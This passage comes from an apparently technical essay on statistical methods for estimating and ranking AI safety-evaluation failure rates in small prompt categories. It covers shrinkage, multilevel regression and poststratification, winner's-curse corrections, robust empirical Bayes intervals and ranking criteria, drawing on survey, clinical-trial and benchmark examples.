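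The statistical model can also predict the failure rate in an untested cell. Suppose the model under test fails on 4% of cybercrime prompts in ordinary English chat (odds of 1 to 24). If Swahili doubles the odds and role-play triples them, the predicted odds for cybercrime role-play in Swahili are 6 to 24, or a failure rate of 20%. The data contain no information about $d_{tlf}$ for this cell, so the prediction uses zero. If these terms have a standard deviation of 0.5 in the other cells, the 95% range for the failure rate is 9% to 40%, even if everything else is known exactly.

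The second step, poststratification, combines the cell predictions into a rate for a larger group, weighting each cell by its share of the target population:

$$\hat p_g = \sum_{c \in g} \pi_c\, \hat p_c, \qquad \sum_{c \in g}\pi_c = 1.$$

In the example, the failure rate for cybercrime in ordinary chat is 4% in English and 7.7% in Swahili. A benchmark with equal numbers of prompts in each language would give an average of 5.8%. If 95% of real requests are in English and the rest are in Swahili, the overall rate in real use is 4.2%. Evaluators who want a separate figure for every cell can skip this weighting by use.

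### Where the population weights come from

Opinion researchers take their weights from a census, but no census of prompts exists, so evaluators must first decide which population of prompts the average should represent. Usage logs could supply weights for ordinary users, but not for attackers, who may use role-play far more often. Without such data, evaluators can choose the weights, for example by counting every language equally, but the result is an average over a hypothetical population.

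Logs from users who agreed to share their data may also be unrepresentative. Kawano and colleagues repeat Xiao-Li Meng's calculation for a survey of three million people in a population of 300 million. If the correlation between taking part and giving a certain answer is only 0.005, the survey is no more accurate than a random sample of about 400 people.

Records may give the share of prompts in each language and in each format, but not in each combination of the two. *Bounding MrP* (Marbach, 2026) calculates the lowest and highest estimates that such incomplete records allow. Suppose 10% of cybercrime requests are in Swahili and 10% use role-play. The overlap could be anything from zero to 10%. With the failure rates above, the overall failure rate is between 5.1% and 5.6%, so the missing information hardly matters. But if Swahili role-play prompts failed 60% of the time instead of 20%,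 the upper limit would be 9.6%.

Marbach found the same pattern in Swiss referendums. The census doesn't record which party people support, so earlier researchers had combined census tables with election results by assuming how the two were related. Marbach made no such assumption, and the bounds for the 26 cantons were still narrow in the four referendums he examined. In three of them, every estimate within the bounds had a lower total error than the standard method, which based its weights on census variables alone. The model had no interactions between party and the other variables, and adding them made the bounds much wider.

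### A test on 32 groups of patients

Herlihy, Truong and colleagues (2024), in *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups*, tested several of these methods on a classifier they had trained to predict whether diabetes patients would return to hospital within 30 days. They used 73,988 admissions not used in training as the ground truth, and repeatedly drew evaluation sets of 5,000 records from them, divided into 32 groups by race, age and gender. Eight of the groups had fewer than ten records, and nearly half had fewer than 25. An evaluation set included 2,689 women, for example, but only six who were Hispanic and over 80.

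They compared five estimators on six measures of performance, including accuracy and the false negative rate. The first was the direct estimate. The second and third, a James–Stein estimator and an empirical Bayes estimator, shrink the direct estimates toward a common mean. James–Stein shrinks every group's estimate by the same proportion, while empirical Bayes shrinks the estimates for small groups more.

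The fourth method, from *Model-based metrics* (Miller, Gatys and colleagues, 2021), models the scores that a classifier gives to individual patients. It describes how the scores depend on the patient's group, other characteristics and true outcome, then calculates the performance measures from the fitted distribution. It needs a score for each case, so it doesn't work for results that are only pass or fail.

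The fifth, *structured regression*, is Herlihy and colleagues' own method. It predicts each group's result from indicators for race, age and gender, seven other facts such as the average number of earlier hospital visits, and a separate indicator for each of the 32 groups. In the notation used here, it chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_i \frac{(\beta_0+z_i^\top\beta-\hat p_i)^2}{V_i} + \lambda\sum_j|\beta_j|.$$

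The first sum measures how well the predictions fit the observed rates, with less weight on noisy rates. The second penalises large coefficients. The group indicators reproduce the direct estimates exactly when $\lambda=0$, and every group gets the same estimate when $\lambda$ is very large. The method sets $\lambda$ by cross-validation.

Across 20 evaluation sets, James–Stein, empirical Bayes and structured regression were much more accurate than both the direct estimates and Miller and colleagues' method. The improvement was greatest in groups with at most 25 records. Structured regression tended to be best in these small groups, and empirical Bayes was slightly better in large ones, but the three were close. Most of the gain therefore came from pooling, and the auxiliary information added little. For hospital patients, the known facts may not predict much beyond the average.

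Structured regression did give better intervals. They contained the true value about as often as they should have, averaged over groups, and were up to 20% narrower than those around the direct estimates. Intervals from Miller and colleagues' method were narrower still but missed the true value too often. Herlihy and colleagues knew of no standard procedure for intervals around their James–Stein and empirical Bayes estimates, so they didn't test any.

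Even the intervals around the direct estimates relied on some pooling, because they used a single per-record variance, estimated from all the data and assumed to be the same in every group. When Herlihy and colleagues estimated this variance separately for each group, the intervals missed the true value too often.

They also analysed how five speech recognition systems transcribed recordings of 105 people. The systems made the most errors for Black men. The effect of race seemed to depend on gender when all 4,282 snippets of speech were treated as independent, but the evidence for this interaction disappeared when the analysis used one average per speaker. Treating many variants of the same prompt as independent could mislead evaluators in the same way.

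### Borrowing from other tests

Some of the same researchers then looked for information outside the evaluation. Several companies often buy the same AI model, and each tests it on its own data. *SureMap* (Khodak, Mackey and colleagues, 2024) uses the group averages from one company's test to improve the estimates in another's. The companies need to share only their averages, group sizes and an estimate of the variance, not the underlying records.

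SureMap builds each group's expected result from a shared effect, an effect for each attribute and an effect for each combination, much like the multilevel model above but without the logit. To decide how large these effects should be, it uses a formula by Stein that estimates the error of a shrinkage method without knowing the true values. Suppose each estimate moves a share $B_i$ of its distance $d_i$ toward a fixed prediction. The expected total squared error, with each error divided by its sampling variance, is the average of

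$$K + \sum_i\left(\frac{B_i^2d_i^2}{V_i} - 2B_i\right).$$

With no shrinkage, the formula equals $K$. The term $-2B_i$ lowers the total to account for the noise removed, and the squared term raises it when estimates move far from the data. The formula assumes normal noise but doesn't assume that the prediction is accurate, so choosing the settings that minimise it guards against a misleading prediction.

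Khodak and colleagues report that SureMap always matched strong existing methods on a single test and clearly improved on them in some cases with crossed attributes. With data from several clients, it was more accurate in every setting they tried, and even one additional client helped. They also found that when data were scarce, the James–Stein estimator often did worse than using the overall average for every group, so its good result on the hospital data doesn't hold everywhere.

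### Synthetic respondents and cells without data

Language models can also supply auxiliary information by answering survey questions as people of a given age, sex and background. In *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, Kim (2026) tested whether these synthetic respondents improve on ordinary survey methods. Kim registered the ten estimators, the error measures and the rule for declaring a winner before the main analysis, although a pilot had informed the predictions.

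Kim estimated the share of Koreans who use services such as YouTube and messaging apps, in 14 cells defined by sex and age. Kim drew 200 samples of each size, from 50 to 800 people, from a national survey of 8,675 and compared the estimates with the full survey. A simple multilevel model was more accurate than direct estimation at every sample size. The model was registered as MRP, although it estimated the cells themselves and needed no reweighting. Its average error fell from 8.8 points with 50 respondents to 3.0 with 800. With 100 respondents, it was about as accurate as direct estimation with 384.

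Kim then removed each cell from the sample in turn and tried to predict it from the others. The table shows the average error for the missing cell, in percentage points.

| Method | 50 respondents | 800 respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Beta-binomial model with a common mean | 14.2 | 12.6 |
| Synthetic answers as a prior for each cell | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Multilevel model | 11.1 | 4.6 |
| Multilevel model with synthetic answers as a predictor | 8.3 | 3.7 |

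A common mean was of little use for a cell without data, but the multilevel model could use data from the same age group of the other sex. This is much stronger evidence for using auxiliary information than the hospital test, where every method had at least a few records.

The second row is constant because the estimate for a cell with no respondents is just the prior average, no matter how many people answered in other cells. When the synthetic answers are used as a predictor instead, the model estimates from the observed cells how much weight to give them. They can then help even if they are far too high everywhere, as long as they are higher in the cells where the real answers are higher. Kim also estimated the bias of the synthetic answers in the observed cells and subtracted it. With the better of two language models, this reduced the error to 9.5 points with 50 respondents.

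The last row of the table is less certain than the others because Kim added that method after seeing the registered results. The method uses answers from Gemini, Google's language model. Answers from the other model, EXAONE, reduced the error by less than a point. For safety evaluations where some cells have no prompts, the results suggest using failure rates from an older model or a simulated test as predictors rather than fixed priors.

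A large old survey can also be more accurate than a model fitted to a small new one. The previous year's full survey, with 9,699 respondents, had an average error of 3.7 points, lower than that of every method that used only 50 or 100 new respondents. This was because of its size, since a sample from the previous year as small as the new ones did worse than the multilevel model.

### When the predictors are weak

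A regression can be badly wrong about a particular category. Suppose it predicts a failure rate of 2% for category B, and the differences between categories that it doesn't explain have a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points. B failed on two of its ten prompts, but the regression gives this result a weight of only 16% and estimates a rate of 4.9%, with a 95% interval that ends at about 8%. If B's true rate is 20%, the evaluators would have been better off without the predictor, because it pulled the estimate far too low and made the interval too narrow to include the true rate.

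The Fay–Herriot model gives some protection against poor predictions. If the predictions are poor in general, the estimated $\tau^2$ is large and each category keeps more weight on its own data. With useless predictors, the result is close to shrinkage toward a common mean, plus some noise from the extra coefficients. But $\tau^2$ describes the typical error of the predictions, so it protects poorly against one category that differs from the rest for a reason nobody has recorded. It gives no protection for a cell with no prompts, because that cell's estimate comes entirely from the prediction.

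Survey researchers have seen such failures. In 2013, Buttice and Highton compared MRP estimates across 89 issues and, according to Kim's summary, found that the method's advantage depended on strong predictors and an adequate sample. In opinion research, the strongest predictors are often facts such as party support, which censuses rarely collect. Evaluators may likewise know the language of every prompt but not whether the model's training data included similar requests.

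In Kim's study, the multilevel model's 95% intervals contained the true value only 86% of the time with 50 respondents and 82% with 800. More data made the intervals narrower without removing the error in the model. When Kim fitted the model to one year and tested it on the next, coverage fell from 69% to 52% as the sample grew. With 100 respondents, coverage was only 68% in the cells with rates closest to 0 or 100%, which is where most failure rates lie. Part of the shortfall may be because the model ignored the survey weights used in the target figures. The study covers only one country and 14 cells, but it gives good reason to doubt that 95% intervals from such a model will contain the true value 95% of the time.

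Miller and colleagues recommend comparing the model's predictions on unseen data with those of a simple description of each group on its own. If the simple description predicts significantly better, the analyst should revise the model, and if no revision works, return to direct estimates. Kim proposes testing any source of auxiliary information on cells left out of the fit, at several sample sizes, because a test on observed cells alone can fail to reveal that a method merely repeats its prior.

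Evaluators with 40 categories can leave out each one in turn, predict its failure rate from the other 39 and compare the prediction with the observed rate. For D, which has 400 prompts, an error of five points would be clear evidence against the model. For B or C, the same error could easily be sampling noise, so the check is weakest for the categories that depend most on the prediction. Evaluators can strengthen the check by writing more prompts for a few small categories, chosen at random, and seeing whether the predictions are accurate for those categories too.

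## Can a shrunken estimate be trusted for the worst category?

Shrinkage lowers A's estimated failure rate from 12% to 9.3% in the running example. Statisticians who estimate each category separately would correct A's lower bound for selection if the evaluators picked A for its high rate. Many Bayesians reply that 9.3% needs no further correction however A was picked, which is true if the prior is right. But the estimate for the worst category depends heavily on the upper tail of the prior, and few categories have rates high enough to show what that tail looks like.

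### Why selection does no harm when the prior is correct

Let $x$ stand for the failure counts of all 40 categories and $w$ for the category with the highest observed rate. Anyone who knows $x$ can work out $w$, so learning $w$ adds no information:

$$\Pr(p_i \mid x,\; w = i) = \Pr(p_i \mid x).$$

The posterior for the worst category is therefore the same as if the evaluators had chosen that category in advance. This seems to contradict the winner's curse, so the statistician Philip Dawid described it as a paradox in 1994, and Stephen Senn discussed it again in 2008.

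Picking out a category because it had the worst result doesn't bias its shrunken estimate if the prior is right. If the true rates in thousands of evaluations all come from Beta(1, 24), the categories with six failures in 50 prompts have true rates that average 7/75, or 9.3%, which is also their shrunken estimate. Whether one of these categories was the worst in its table depended on the results of the other categories, which have no bearing on its own true rate. The average is therefore 9.3% both for those that were the worst and for those that weren't, and the observed 12% is too high on average for both groups.

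The same prior gives the average results for the top category in a table of 40:

| Prompts per category | Highest observed rate | Shrunken estimate for that category | True rate of that category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 27.3% | 10.7% | 10.7% |
| 50 | 19.0% | 14.0% | 14.0% |
| 400 | 16.6% | 15.8% | 15.8% |

With ten prompts per category, the raw maximum is more than double the true rate behind it, and shrinkage removes the whole bias.

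Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2009), in *Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons*, use this kind of reasoning to argue for multilevel models instead of corrections like Bonferroni's. Such corrections usually just widen the intervals, whereas partial pooling makes the estimates themselves more accurate. They point out that the gain is largest when the groups differ little, which is also when false alarms from multiple comparisons are most common.

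The argument fails if the prior is wrong. Suppose all 40 categories have a true failure rate of 4% and 50 prompts each, so the highest observed rate averages 11%. With a Beta(1, 24) prior, an analyst would estimate 8.6% for the top category, more than twice its true rate, because this prior overstates how much the categories differ. Estimating the prior from the data would usually shrink the estimate much more and make it more accurate. The analysis must also include everything that influenced the choice of category. If the evaluators single out a category because users complained about it, the complaints are evidence about its failure rate, so the posterior should account for them.

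### Tweedie's formula

The statistician Bradley Efron showed how to correct for selection without first assuming a shape for the prior. His method uses Tweedie's formula. Let $z$ be an estimate with a normally distributed error of known variance $\sigma^2$, let $\theta$ be the true value behind it, and let $m(z)$ be the density of the estimates across all categories. This density is an average of normal curves centred on the true values. Differentiating it gives

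$$\frac{m'(z)}{m(z)} = \frac{\operatorname{E}[\theta \mid z] - z}{\sigma^2},$$

and therefore

$$\operatorname{E}[\theta \mid z] = z + \sigma^2\,\frac{d}{dz}\log m(z).$$

Like Robbins's formula for counts, this formula no longer contains the prior, so an analyst needs only a smooth curve through the histogram of the estimates. The curve has a negative slope to the right of its peak, so the formula moves high estimates down.

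Geneticists use the formula to correct the apparent effects of gene variants that stand out in a scan of the whole genome. *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse* contrasts it with the conditional method, which corrects each variant's estimate without using the others. Genome scans include so many variants that the histogram of estimates has plenty of data except at its very ends. A table of 40 categories may have only one estimate in the region that matters, so the slope of the histogram there is mostly a guess.

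The formula also shows why the tail of the prior matters so much. Suppose an estimate lies five standard errors above the mean. If the true values follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one standard error, $\log m$ gets steeper with distance from the mean, and the formula lowers the estimate by 2.5 standard errors. If they follow a Laplace distribution, which has exponential tails, with the same variance, the slope levels off and the reduction is 1.4. If they follow a Cauchy distribution of similar width, which has much heavier tails, the slope approaches zero and the reduction is only about 0.4. These three priors can be hard to tell apart near the centre, where most of the data lie.

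### A true outlier in a small category

Suppose that one category truly fails 30% of the time and that its ten prompts produce three failures. The direct estimate is exactly right. Under Beta(1, 24), the shrunken estimate is

$$\frac{1+3}{25+10} = 11.4\%,$$

and the posterior probability that the true rate is 30% or more is only 0.3%. The estimate is this low because a rate above 30% is extremely rare under Beta(1, 24), with a probability of $0.7^{24}$, or about one category in 5,000. The category would need roughly 105 prompts, with failures at the true rate, before the shrunken estimate came within five points of 30%.

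Now suppose that the analyst allows for a few unusually bad categories. The prior gives a weight of 0.975 to Beta(1, 24) and 0.025 to Beta(3, 7), which has an average of 30%. Bayes' rule updates these weights according to how well each part predicts the result. Three failures in ten have a probability of 1.6% under the first part and 18.6% under the second, so the weight of the second part rises to

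$$\frac{0.025 \times 0.186}{0.025 \times 0.186 + 0.975 \times 0.0155} = 0.23.$$

The shrunken estimate is 11.4% for the first part and 30% for the second, and their weighted average is about 16%. The probability that the true rate is at least 30% rises from 0.3% to 11%.

| Result | Beta(1, 24) | With 2.5% weight on Beta(3, 7) |
|---|---|---|
| A: 6 of 50 | 9.3% | 9.5% |
| B: 2 of 10 | 8.6% | 9.8% |
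| C: 0 of 10 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| D: 20 of 400 | 4.9% | 4.9% |
| Outlier: 3 of 10 | 11.4% | 15.8% |
| Outlier: 15 of 50 | 21.3% | 27.5% |

The second part of the prior matters most for small categories with several failures. It puts B back above A, even though it describes just one category in 40 on average. It hardly affects C or D, and C's 95% upper bound rises only from 8.4% to 8.6%.

The data can't settle whether the second part belongs in the prior. If it does, 36% of tables with 40 categories ($0.975^{40}$) will still contain no category from it. Three failures in ten wouldn't be suspicious under Beta(1, 24) either, because 56% of tables with 40 ten-prompt categories would have at least one category with three or more failures. Five or more failures would be a warning sign, since fewer than 4% of such tables would have a category with that many under the same prior. But a category with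 a true rate of 30% produces five or more failures in ten only 15% of the time. When categories are small, checking the prior against the results will therefore usually miss the outliers it should detect.

### Priors and rules that spare the outliers

The simplest protection is to limit how far shrinkage can move an estimate. Statisticians call this a limited-translation rule, and Efron and Morris used one to improve their estimate for Clemente. With a limit of one standard error, calculated at the shrunken rate, the estimate for the category with three failures in ten can move by at most 10 percentage points, so it becomes 20% instead of 11.4%. B's estimate becomes 11% instead of 8.6%. A keeps its full shrinkage because it moves by less than its standard error. The rule treats bad and unlucky categories alike, so it brings back some of the winner's curse for every high rate that was due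 to luck.

A mixture prior such as the one above responds more gradually, but someone must choose its weights. Raising the weight on Beta(3, 7) from 1% to 5% raises the estimate for three failures in ten from 13.4% to 18.6%. Evaluators could base the weight on earlier tests by counting how often a category proved far worse than the others once it had enough prompts.

The horseshoe prior is a smoother alternative that statisticians often use for regression effects. Each effect $\beta_k$ has a normal prior with mean zero and standard deviation $\tau\lambda_k$. The effects share the scale $\tau$, but each has its own multiplier $\lambda_k$, drawn from a heavy-tailed distribution. A small $\tau$ pulls most effects close to zero, but an effect with a large multiplier can stay large. In one version with an added limit on extreme values, half the effects are smaller than 0.02 in absolute value and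 one in 20 is larger than 0.68. A normal prior with the same median absolute value would almost never produce an effect that large.

An outlier can also spoil the estimates for other categories. *Adaptively Robust Small Area Estimation* (Kurisu, Ishihara and Sugasawa, 2021) proves that in the Fay–Herriot model, shrinkage disappears for every area if one area's result moves far enough from the rest. The outlier inflates the estimated variance between areas, and a larger variance means less shrinkage.

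The effect can be large in a table of 40 categories. Suppose each category has 50 prompts, 39 of them have observed failure rates that average 4%, with a standard deviation of 4.7 points, and the fortieth fails 60% of the time. The method of moments now gives a prior that counts for about 4.6 prompts instead of 25. With this prior, B's estimate would be 15% instead of 8.6%, because of one category that may be unrelated to B.

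Kurisu and colleagues reduce the influence of outliers at both stages. When they fit the regression and the variance, areas far from the prediction count for less. They then shrink each area by

$$w_\gamma(y_i)\,\frac{V_i}{\tau^2+V_i}\,(y_i - z_i^\top\beta),$$

where $y_i$ is the direct estimate and the weight $w_\gamma(y_i)$ falls toward zero as the area moves away from its prediction. An extreme area keeps its direct estimate and the others continue to borrow from one another. The setting $\gamma$ controls how strongly the method discounts outliers, with $\gamma=0$ giving ordinary shrinkage. They choose the value that minimises the total estimated variance, and they prove that with many areas and no outliers this choice settles on zero. The theoretical protection is best when the outliers are well separated from the other areas. A category with 15 failures in 50 prompts may be, but three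 failures in ten are too close to what luck produces in ordinary categories.

Another option is to let the data determine the whole shape of the prior. Ignatiadis and Wager (2020), in *Bias-Aware Confidence Intervals for Empirical Bayes Analysis*, explain that estimates of some features of the prior improve extremely slowly, at a rate that depends on the logarithm of the sample size. They simulated 10,000 observations and estimated the probability that a true effect was positive, given its observed value. The usual method fits a flexible prior and then treats it as correct. In one of two examples, its nominal 90% intervals contained the right probability close to 0% of the time. Greater flexibility improved coverage but could make the intervals very wide, and analysts with real data wouldn't know how much flexibility to allow.

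Their solution is to calculate the largest bias that any prior in a broad class could cause and widen the interval to include it. The analyst still has to choose the class, which they call a difficult question for subject-matter experts. Posterior means are easier to estimate than probabilities like the one in their example, so a flexible prior may still give a reasonable shrunken estimate. But 40 categories are unlikely to reveal the shape of a tail when 10,000 observations can leave such errors elsewhere.

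### Robust intervals and average coverage

Armstrong, Kolesár and Plagborg-Møller (2021), in *Robust Empirical Bayes Confidence Intervals*, keep the ordinary shrunken estimate but drop the assumption that the true values follow a normal distribution. They start from the standard empirical Bayes interval. If estimates shrink toward zero and the weight on each category's own result $Y_i$ is $w$, this interval is

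$$wY_i \pm 1.96\sqrt{w}\,\sigma.$$

They show that if the true values aren't normally distributed, this nominal 95% interval may contain as few as 74% of them. The worst case occurs when shrinkage is very strong. Every interval then extends about 1.96 standard deviations of the true values on either side of the mean, whatever the data, and by Chebyshev's inequality up to $1/1.96^2$, or 26%, of the true values can lie outside that range.

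To repair the interval, they replace the multiplier 1.96 with a larger one that covers the bias from shrinkage. A category with true value $\theta_i$ has a bias of $(w-1)\theta_i$. Dividing this by $w\sigma$, the standard error of the shrunken estimate, gives a standardised bias $b_i$. An interval $wY_i \pm \chi w\sigma$ misses the true value with probability

$$r(b_i,\chi) = \Phi(-\chi-b_i)+\Phi(-\chi+b_i).$$

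The individual biases are unknown, but we can estimate their average square, $\sigma^2/\tau^2$, from the data. Armstrong and colleagues find the distribution of biases with this average square that makes the intervals miss most often, and choose $\chi$ so that even for that distribution the intervals miss at most 5% of the time on average.

For ten-prompt categories in the running example, $w$ is 0.29 and $\sigma$ is 6.1 points. With normal errors, the interval around the direct estimate extends 12 points either way, compared with 6.4 for the standard empirical Bayes interval and 9.6 for the robust interval. Armstrong and colleagues also describe a narrower robust interval that uses the fourth moment of the true values, a measure of how heavy the tails are. When they estimated the effects of American neighbourhoods on children's later incomes, robust intervals averaged 12% to 25% of the length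 of the unshrunken ones.

The robust guarantee is about the average over categories, and this is where it can fail evaluators who care about the worst one. The least favourable distribution in the ten-prompt example has 94% of the categories exactly at the 4% mean and 6% of them about 16 points above it, with true failure rates near 20%. The robust intervals nearly always contain the true rate of an ordinary category. For a bad category, they contain it only 17% of the time. The average is

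$$0.94 \times 100\% + 0.06 \times 17\% \approx 95\%,$$

so the guarantee holds. In a table of 40 categories, two or three would be bad, and their intervals would usually end below their true rates. Using the fourth moment limits how extreme such cases can be, but the guarantee is still an average, and an estimate of the fourth moment from 40 categories rests on a few extreme results.

Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that anyone who shrinks estimates has already chosen accuracy for the group over protection for each member, so it is natural to make the same choice for intervals. They also cite John Pratt's result that if a 95% interval must be valid for each category separately, no method can make it more than 15% shorter on average than the ordinary interval. A researcher comparing hundreds of neighbourhoods may well give up that separate guarantee for shorter intervals,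 but a developer who has to show that no category is dangerous needs it for every category.

### The highest estimate and the highest true rate

Even with a correct prior, the highest shrunken estimate is on average lower than the highest true rate in the table. When 40 true rates are drawn from Beta(1, 24), the highest of them averages 16.2%, while the highest shrunken estimate averages 10.7% with ten prompts per category and 14.0% with 50. Those estimates are correct on average for the category ranked worst, but they are too low for the highest true rate because another category may have it.

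Jensen's inequality, which proved that the raw maximum is too high, also proves that the highest posterior mean is too low:

$$\operatorname{E}\left[\max_i p_i \mid x\right] \ge \max_i \operatorname{E}[p_i \mid x].$$

For example, A and B have shrunken estimates of 9.3% and 8.6%, but each true rate could be several points higher or lower. The higher of the two true rates is about 11% on average.

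Analysts can estimate the left side of the inequality by simulation. They draw one failure rate for each category from its posterior, record the highest of the 40, and repeat this thousands of times. The average of these maximums estimates the highest true rate, and their 95th percentile is a 95% upper bound for it. If the prior has unknown parameters, analysts must draw those first in each round and use the same values for all 40 categories, because an error in the shared prior affects every category. Over many tests with the correct prior, the average maximum is 16.2%, as it should be.

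Constrained estimates are a quicker alternative, which Thomas Louis proposed in 1984. Shrunken estimates are less spread out than the true rates. If $w$ is the weight on a category's own data, their variance is $w\tau^2$ instead of $\tau^2$. Dividing each estimate's distance from the mean by $\sqrt{w}$ restores the missing spread. For categories of equal size, this gives

$$\mu + \sqrt{w}\,(\hat p_i - \mu)$$

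in place of $\mu + w(\hat p_i - \mu)$. In the tables of 40 categories, the highest constrained estimate averages 16.4% with ten prompts per category and 16.2% with 50, very close to the highest true rate. It is a poor estimate for the category it belongs to, though, since that category's true rate averages only 10.7% or 14.0%.

A developer who wants to know how much repair the top-ranked category needs should therefore use its ordinary shrunken estimate. Someone estimating how bad the worst category might be needs the simulated maximum, which relies even more on the prior's upper tail. Ten prompts per category are too few to rule out high rates for most categories, so the maximum depends largely on how much probability the prior assigns to those rates.

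### Tests on simulated clinical trials

Medical statisticians face the same choice when a drug seems not to work in one group of patients. In *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups*, Wolbers, Vázquez Rabuñal and colleagues (2024) simulated trials with 1,000 patients, of whom 247 had the event the drug was meant to prevent or delay. They estimated the drug's effect under six scenarios in 25 overlapping subgroups, like those defined by age or region in a real trial. They measured the effect as the logarithm of the hazard ratio, which compares how often events occur with the drug and with the control. A hazard ratio of 1 means the drug has no effect, and lower values mean it helps.

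Shrinkage with a horseshoe prior lowered the typical error over all subgroups by 10% to 41%. The six scenarios had 150 subgroups in total, and the gain came from the 121 whose true effect was close to the overall effect. In the other 29, shrinkage left the typical error about the same (0.23 with it, 0.24 without) but raised the average absolute bias from 0.01 to 0.13. Nominal 95% intervals contained the true effect 89% of the time in these 29 subgroups, and 78% in the worst case.

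*Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues, 2026) includes a simulated scenario in which a drug works in the trial as a whole but not in one subgroup with 30% of the patients. The paper reports the errors for that subgroup and, separately, for whichever subgroup looked worst in each simulated trial. The table gives the results for the paper's recommended prior settings. One-way models shrink the groups of a single variable, such as regions, toward each other, while global models include all the variables at once.

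| Method | Bias, subgroup where the drug fails | Coverage | How often it looked worst | Bias, worst-looking subgroup | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shrinkage | 0.00 | 95% | 51% | 0.29 | 81% |
| One-way, normal prior | −0.14 | 89% | 65% | 0.03 | 92% |
| Global, horseshoe prior | −0.20 | 81% | 65% | −0.04 | 91% |

Shrinkage was worse for the subgroup where the drug truly failed. A bias of −0.20 makes a useless drug appear to cut the event rate by 18%. But researchers with real data don't know which subgroup that is. For the subgroup that looked worst, shrinkage was much better on every measure, and it also identified the right subgroup more often.

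The small bias for the worst-looking subgroup is an average over two kinds of trial. The shrunken estimate was probably too favourable when the drug really did fail in that subgroup, and too unfavourable when the drug failed in a different one. These errors roughly cancelled in this scenario, but they might not if the failing subgroup were smaller or more extreme.

The results give some support to heavy-tailed priors. In the later study, a global model with a normal prior found the failing subgroup 62% of the time, slightly less often than the horseshoe, and had lower coverage. In the 2024 simulations, a ridge penalty, which also corresponds to a normal prior, found it only 20% of the time. The shape of the prior can't fully explain that low rate, because both methods use a normal prior. The ridge method set the amount of shrinkage by cross-validation, which may have contributed.

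A second simulation, with a continuous outcome and 15 subgroups, had similar results. The least responsive subgroup had the worst estimate in 70% of trials without shrinkage and in about 90% with global models. Much of this improvement came from adjusting for patients' other characteristics, since one-way models with the same adjustment reached 87% to 89%.

The GALLIUM trial shows how much a shrunken estimate can depend on the prior. The trial compared two treatments for a type of lymphoma, and the new one had an overall hazard ratio of 0.66. In low-risk patients, who had only 40 events, the hazard ratio was 1.17 (interval 0.63 to 2.19), which suggests harm. Wolbers and colleagues obtained shrunken estimates for these patients from 0.68 to 0.89, depending on the model and prior. All suggest a benefit, but the true value is unknown.

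Safety evaluations would often be a harder test of shrinkage. Every subgroup in the first simulation had at least 15% of the patients, and the failing subgroup was only about two standard errors from the overall effect. A ten-prompt category with a true failure rate of 30% has much less data and is further from the mean, so shrinkage could understate its failure rate by more.

### When to correct the estimate for a winner

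Shrinkage isn't always the best correction, even when the prior is reasonable, because people want different things from an estimate. Berman and colleagues compared corrections for product experiments and recommend empirical Bayes shrinkage for the lowest mean squared error when two versions of a product are equally good. It also had the lowest mean squared error in simulations based on a commercial testing platform, with up to ten versions and a mixture of small and zero effects.

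They recommend other methods for other purposes. On the platform data, cross-fitting estimated the chosen version's true value with the least bias. This method swaps the two halves of a split sample and averages the results. Intervals based on empirical likelihood, which assumes no particular distribution for the data, had the most reliable coverage, and the uncorrected averages were best for choosing a version. They warn that shrinkage can have a downward bias when one version is far better than the rest, and that a handful of versions gives a poor estimate of how much the true values differ. Having forty categories improves that estimate but does not reduce the downward bias.

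Mean squared error also penalizes an estimate that is five points too low the same as one that is five points too high. If underestimating a failure rate is nine times as bad for a developer as overestimating it by the same amount, the best figure to report is the 90th percentile of the posterior. For three failures in ten, this is 19% under Beta(1, 24) and 31% under the mixture prior. Reporting this more cautious figure therefore helps only if the prior allows for categories with high failure rates.

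Decisions based on a model's predictions can also bring back the winner's curse. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) studies policies that choose a treatment for each person, such as the city where a refugee will settle. In a simulation where no policy could raise employment above random assignment, the usual evaluation method reported gains of around 60%. Shrinkage contributes by pulling predictions toward a default value where data are thin, and the search for a good policy then favours choices that these errors make look better than they are. Fitting separate models to separate halves of the data doesn't remove the bias, because both models can make the same systematic error.

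A developer might, for example, let a model answer freely in every category with a low predicted failure rate. Categories with few prompts but high true failure rates would tend to pass, because their estimates shrink the most toward a low average. Retesting those categories on new prompts would expose the error.

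## How to rank categories when the rates are uncertain

Evaluators who have a good estimate for every category still have to decide how to rank them. In the running example, B ranks above A by observed failure rate (20% against 12%) and by 95% upper bound under the shared prior (17% against 15%), but A ranks above B by shrunken estimate (9.3% against 8.6%). The orders differ because B has fewer prompts. Under the prior, the standard deviation of the true rate is 4.7 points for B and 3.3 for A, so B is more likely than A to have a very high rate and also more likely to have a very low one.

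The ranking criteria agree if every category has the same number of prompts. Gu and Koenker (2020) prove in *Invidious Comparisons* that, for normally distributed estimates with equal variances, ranking by posterior mean gives the same order as ranking by the probability of a high value. The same is true of failure counts with a shared beta prior, because each extra failure shifts the whole posterior distribution toward higher failure rates. All the criteria below would therefore give the same order, with many ties, on SORRY-Bench, which has ten prompts in each category, but they could differ on HarmBench, where categories have between 22 and 100 prompts.

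### Six criteria and the decisions they serve

The table shows the results of applying six criteria to the running example, two of them at more than one setting. The expected ranks and the chances of being among the worst are calculated by treating the true rates of the other 36 categories as draws from the Beta(1, 24) prior.

| Criterion | A (6 of 50) | B (2 of 10) | C (0 of 10) | D (20 of 400) | Worst |
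|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rate | 12% | 20% | 0% | 5% | B |
| Posterior mean | 9.3% | 8.6% | 2.9% | 4.9% | A |
| Expected rank among 40 (1 = worst) | 6.3 | 8.9 | 24.7 | 13.9 | A |
| Chance that the rate exceeds 5% | 92% | 76% | 17% | 45% | A |
| Chance that the rate exceeds 15% | 6% | 10% | 0.4% | 0% | B |
| Chance of being among the worst four | 44% | 36% | 3% | under 1% | A |
| Chance of being the single worst | 9% | 11% | 1% | 0% | B |
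| 95% upper bound | 15% | 17% | 8% | 7% | B |

Ranking by observed rate makes sense when only the test prompts matter, for instance when developers have a fixed list of known attacks to block. There is then no sampling error, so the observed rates are the actual failure rates on that list. If the prompts stand for a wider population, this ranking puts too many small categories at the top and bottom.

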